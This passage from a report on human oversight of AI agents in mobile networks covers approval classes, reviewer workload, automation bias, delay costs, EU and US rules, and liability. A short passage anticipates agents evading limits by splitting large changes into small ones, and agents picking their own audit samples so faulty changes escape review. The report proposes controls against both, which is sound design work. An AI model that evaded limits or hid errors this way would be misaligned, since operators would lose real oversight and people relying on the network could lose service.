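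RAN Guardian's figures don't show how often it fails, either. Even if all of its first 100 actions had been right, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the calculation used earlier for MX-AI. Deutsche Telekom doesn't say how many were right, or compare the five adjusted Carnival sites with similar sites that it left alone. Its two announcements also give different time savings, perhaps for different jobs. At launch, it said that jobs of roughly an hour now took a few minutes, and a few months later it said that managing a major event had gone from hours to around a minute. Verizon's gains of "up to" 8.9% in downlink and 8% in uplink throughput are best cases, and the average cell may have gained much less.

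It seems that a few operators let software change radio settings on its own, and that one of them uses language-model agents to do so. There is no public data on how often those agents make things worse. *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) reports that the AI-Native Telco Index, an industry survey, found few genuinely agentic systems in production anywhere.

### Sorting changes into classes

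An operator needs a rule that ordinary code can apply to each proposal before it reaches the network. Three rules are enough for most purposes:

- *Act and report.* The software makes the change and logs it, and people check a sample later.
- *Act unless stopped.* The software announces the change, waits for a set time (say, 30 minutes) and goes ahead if nobody objects.
- *Wait for approval.* Nothing happens until a named person agrees.

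A change's class depends first on how much of the network it affects, how quickly undoing it would restore service, and what it could do to emergency calls. The limits below are invented, and each operator would have to set its own.

| | Act and report | Act unless stopped | Wait for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Up to 10 cells | 11 to 100 cells | Over 100 cells, a template or any shared equipment |
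| Undo restores service | Within 2 minutes | Within 15 minutes | Later, or not fully |
| Emergency calls | Tested limits keep them working | Another cell or carrier would take them | They could fail, or their priority changes |

The strictest answer decides. A change to three cells that could block emergency calls waits for approval, however easy it is to undo.

The fourth consideration is the time available. If people would suffer before anyone could answer a request for approval, the software may act at once, but only by following a plan that people approved beforehand for that situation.

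Here are five changes sorted in this way:

| Change | Reach | Undo | Emergency calls | Time available | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift a handover margin by 0.5 dB within tested limits | 1 cell | 1 minute | Keep working | Hours | Act and report |
| Switch off a second carrier overnight | 40 cells | 5 minutes | First carrier takes them | Hours | Act unless stopped |
| Raise the emergency slice's share from 10% to 30% at the stadium | 8 cells | Almost at once | Priority changes | Hours | Wait for approval |
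| Delete a filter on routers next to the core | Whole network | Hours | Could fail everywhere | Days | Wait for approval, by two people |
| Raise power around 30 sites that a storm has cut off | 120 cells | 1 minute | Restores some | None | Act at once under an approved plan |

Under two of the three tests, the agent could make the stadium change alone. The change moves up a class because it affects who gets capacity during an emergency, and people in the crowd may be calling for help through the same cells. Waiting for approval does almost no harm here, since the request arrives hours before the match. Once the duty manager has approved the policy, the agent can move the share between 30% and 40% during the match under "act and report".

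With "act unless stopped", silence may only mean that nobody looked at the change. The software should therefore confirm that someone is on duty before the waiting time starts, and hold the change if nobody is.

An agent could also stay under the limits on how many cells a change may affect by splitting one large change into many small ones, so the code has to count the cells that each type of change has affected that day, across all agents. Any proposal that fits no class should wait for approval.

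To apply Orange's idea of earning trust step by step, an operator needs a numerical threshold. For example, it might move a type of change to a looser approval class once it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such changes go wrong. That would take about 300 changes of that type in a row without a failure. Successes with different work, which led Rogers to lower its risk rating, should not count.

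### The load on reviewers

Suppose an operator has 10,000 cells, its agents propose one change per cell per day, and a person needs 2 minutes to review each one. (These figures, and the ones in the next table, are invented.) Approving everything would take

10,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours a day,

or about 42 eight-hour shifts, before breaks. If the operator assigned a single reviewer, that person would have 2.9 seconds per change.

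Sorting makes the job manageable, and leaves more time for the changes that matter:

| Class | Changes a day | What people do | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act and report | 9,500 | Check 95 of them afterwards, 10 minutes each | 15.8 |
| Act unless stopped | 400 | Look at each for 1 minute | 6.7 |
| Wait for approval | 100 | Review each for 10 minutes | 16.7 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 39.2 |

That is about five shifts. The operator has to pick the 95 changes at random, because an agent that chose its own sample could leave out the problematic ones. A 1% check can estimate the error rate, but it will miss most individual mistakes, so stop rules have to catch those.

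People could not spend even one minute reviewing each change at a full stadium. Jenny Lindqvist of Ericsson, quoted in ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa*, says that a stadium with 75,000 spectators has about 8,000 parameters that need adjusting some 1,200 times a minute, which would take around 100 people without automation. Ericsson sells the automation, so the adjustment rate may be too high. But if it is roughly right, reviewing each adjustment for 2 minutes would keep 2,400 people busy at once. People can approve only the policy and limits that software must follow when it makes such adjustments.

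### Why hurried approval is weak protection

Suppose 1 in 200 proposals is bad. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is then right 99.5% of the time, so the approval record looks excellent and the reviewer comes to think that reading is a waste of effort.

Psychologists call the resulting habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to point them out. When the aid recommended something wrong, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments on the screen contradicted it.

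Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

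None of these people were network engineers, and spotting a faulty handover margin is different from spotting a tumour. Still, the radiologists were judging the kind of images they see at work, and they didn't have to review hundreds in a shift. There is little reason to expect an engineer with 2.9 seconds per change to do better.

An operator can measure how well its reviewers catch bad changes by mixing proposals with known faults into the queue and counting how many they reject. The gateway must refuse to apply these proposals even if a reviewer approves them. A reviewer who catches only 3 out of 20 delays changes and adds little safety.

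### What a reviewer needs to see

For the stadium request, the duty manager should be able to answer a few plain questions from one screen. Most of the answers must come from the operator's records and measurements, not from the model.

- *What did the operator ask for?* The original sentence, next to a map of the cells that would change.
- *What changes?* The share goes from 10% to 30%, from 17:00 to 23:00.
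- *Who loses?* At most, everyone else's share of a full cell falls from 90% to 70%.
- *How good is the forecast?* The predicted speed for cameras and for other users, with the twin's error at the last full match.
- *What did the checks find?* Including those that failed or didn't run.
- *What else is changing nearby?* Active intents and recent changes in these cells and their neighbours.
- *How does it end?* Which program restores 10%, and whom to call if it doesn't.

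It also matters when the manager sees the agent's choice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI system's advice with designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. These designs reduced blind acceptance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. For the few changes that need scrutiny, the manager could therefore mark the stadium cells on a map before seeing the agent's choice. The manager would then easily notice if the agent had confused the stadium with the hospital.

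The reviewer also needs an easy way to reject a change, because tired people will approve it if approval takes one click and rejection means filling in a form.

### When waiting does the harm

Approval has a cost too, and sometimes it is larger than the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *H* the harm that a wrong one does, *c* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and *D* the harm from the delay. Approval is worth having only if

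c × p × H > D.

Take the storm in the example (again with invented numbers). Raising power in the surrounding cells would save 40 call attempts a minute that now fail, and an engineer at night needs 15 minutes to log in and decide. The delay costs 40 × 15 = 600 calls. Suppose that 2% of such changes are wrong, that a wrong one causes 5,000 failed calls before a stop rule reverses it, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Approval then prevents on average

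0.8 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 80 failed calls,

and costs 600. It would pay only if more than 15% of the proposals were wrong. Insisting on a human signature here would leave people without service in the name of safety.

The result is the reverse for the router filter, because waiting until the next day does almost no harm and a mistake could cut off millions of people.

The formula is less useful when nobody knows *p* or *H*, as is usual with a new agent or a change to the core. An operator also shouldn't use a favourable average to justify a change that has even a small chance of taking down the whole network, because an average doesn't show rare disasters. A failed emergency call should count for far more than an ordinary failed call.

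Human review failed at both AT&T and Optus, as people who favour more autonomy can fairly point out. These failures support moving easy decisions to tested code and giving reviewers fewer, harder cases, but they don't show that the hard cases are safe without human review.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines that infrastructure by reference to an earlier directive on critical entities, which covers providers of public communications networks. So the network is covered, but it is harder to determine whether the agent is a safety component.

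The explanatory part of the 2024 text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. An agent that tunes antennas for speed probably falls outside this description. The formal definition is wider, since it also covers a component whose failure endangers health and safety. An agent that decides how much capacity emergency video gets, or that could block emergency calls, might well meet that definition. An operator should check the Commission's guidelines on classification and take legal advice before assuming that the Act doesn't apply.

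These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this part of the list.

The Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, watch it, override it and stop it, but even for these systems it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The people overseeing the system must also stay aware of automation bias. The company using the system must assign them the necessary authority, ensure they have the competence and training, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. "Act and report" can meet the oversight requirement if someone really can step in, but a review that allows three seconds per change probably doesn't.

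The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, already applies through national laws, whether or not AI is involved. Operators must manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures they use to do this, and can be held liable if the operator breaks these rules. Incidents under NIS2 include anything that compromises the availability of a service, so an agent's mistake can count as well as an attack. After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

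In the United States, FCC rules require operators to submit a notification within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, an initial report within three days and a final report within 30 days. One way a mobile outage qualifies is by lasting at least 30 minutes and potentially affecting at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the minutes). The FCC was revising the reporting system in 2025, so operators should check the current figures.

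Many local mistakes would fall below this threshold. Under the rule as it stood, the operator counted an average number of users for each failed site, regardless of how many people were there. With AT&T's 125 million devices and 60,000 base stations, that is roughly 2,100 per site, so one site would have to be down for about seven hours to reach the threshold. An agent could take a full stadium's only site off the air for the whole match without reaching it. Outages that affect emergency call centres have separate triggers. Operators that want to learn from small failures will have to record them voluntarily.

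### Industry guidance

The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association of operators, suppliers and research institutes, has published guidance on running networks with agents. The guidance defines five levels of AI adoption and matches each to how far an operator has moved its systems to cloud software, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks*. For each level, it sets out the technology, skills and organisation an operator needs, including responsible AI governance and redesigned workflows. This helps a company judge whether it is ready for agents, but an engineer needs to know which rule applies to a particular change.

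TM Forum is working on what Pearce sums up as turning trust into proof. Its own survey shows the need, since far more operators trusted their AI than could produce evidence for that trust. For approval rules, useful evidence would include the number of changes in each class, how many went wrong, how many of the planted faults reviewers caught, and how often someone used the stop button. No operator in the table above has published these figures.

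In Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026), an interview about agents in business software, Sven Giesselbach says companies have to build in human approval and traceability from the start because they can't add control afterwards. This applies to networks too, where an approval step added late has to fit around agents that already act every second.

### Who answers for a bad change

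Suppose the stadium request goes wrong. The model enters the hospital's cells instead of the stadium's, a defect makes the vendor's gateway skip the lookup that would have caught the error, and the duty manager approves the draft in three seconds. Police lose their video, and someone is hurt.

The operator is held responsible first. It holds the licence and the customer contracts, and its duties under NIS2 and the FCC's rules apply whichever supplier made the mistake. Optus was in this position in 2025, although Nokia was doing the work.

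The AI Act assigns responsibility by role. The "provider" develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The "deployer" uses it. An operator that builds its own agent on someone else's model, as Deutsche Telekom did with Gemini, would normally be both. An operator that buys a finished agent is a deployer, but it can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying the agent or giving it a new purpose. For example, this could happen if it bought an agent to balance ordinary traffic and then let it manage emergency traffic. The maker of a general model has its own duties, such as giving companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do.

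An injured person may also have a claim against the suppliers. The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. Courts will have to decide whether a model that picked the wrong cells counts as defective when its documentation warned that it makes mistakes.

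Between the companies, the contract mostly decides who pays. Before the agent controls a live cell, the operator should make sure the contract covers advance notice of any new model version, access to the supplier's logs after an incident, a deadline for help during an outage, and a cap on damages related to the cost of an outage. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

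Elish (2019) coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little real control. An approval step can easily put the duty manager in that position. If the operator gave the manager three seconds to decide, a screen without a map and hundreds of other drafts to get through, the people who designed the approval step made a more serious mistake than the manager did.
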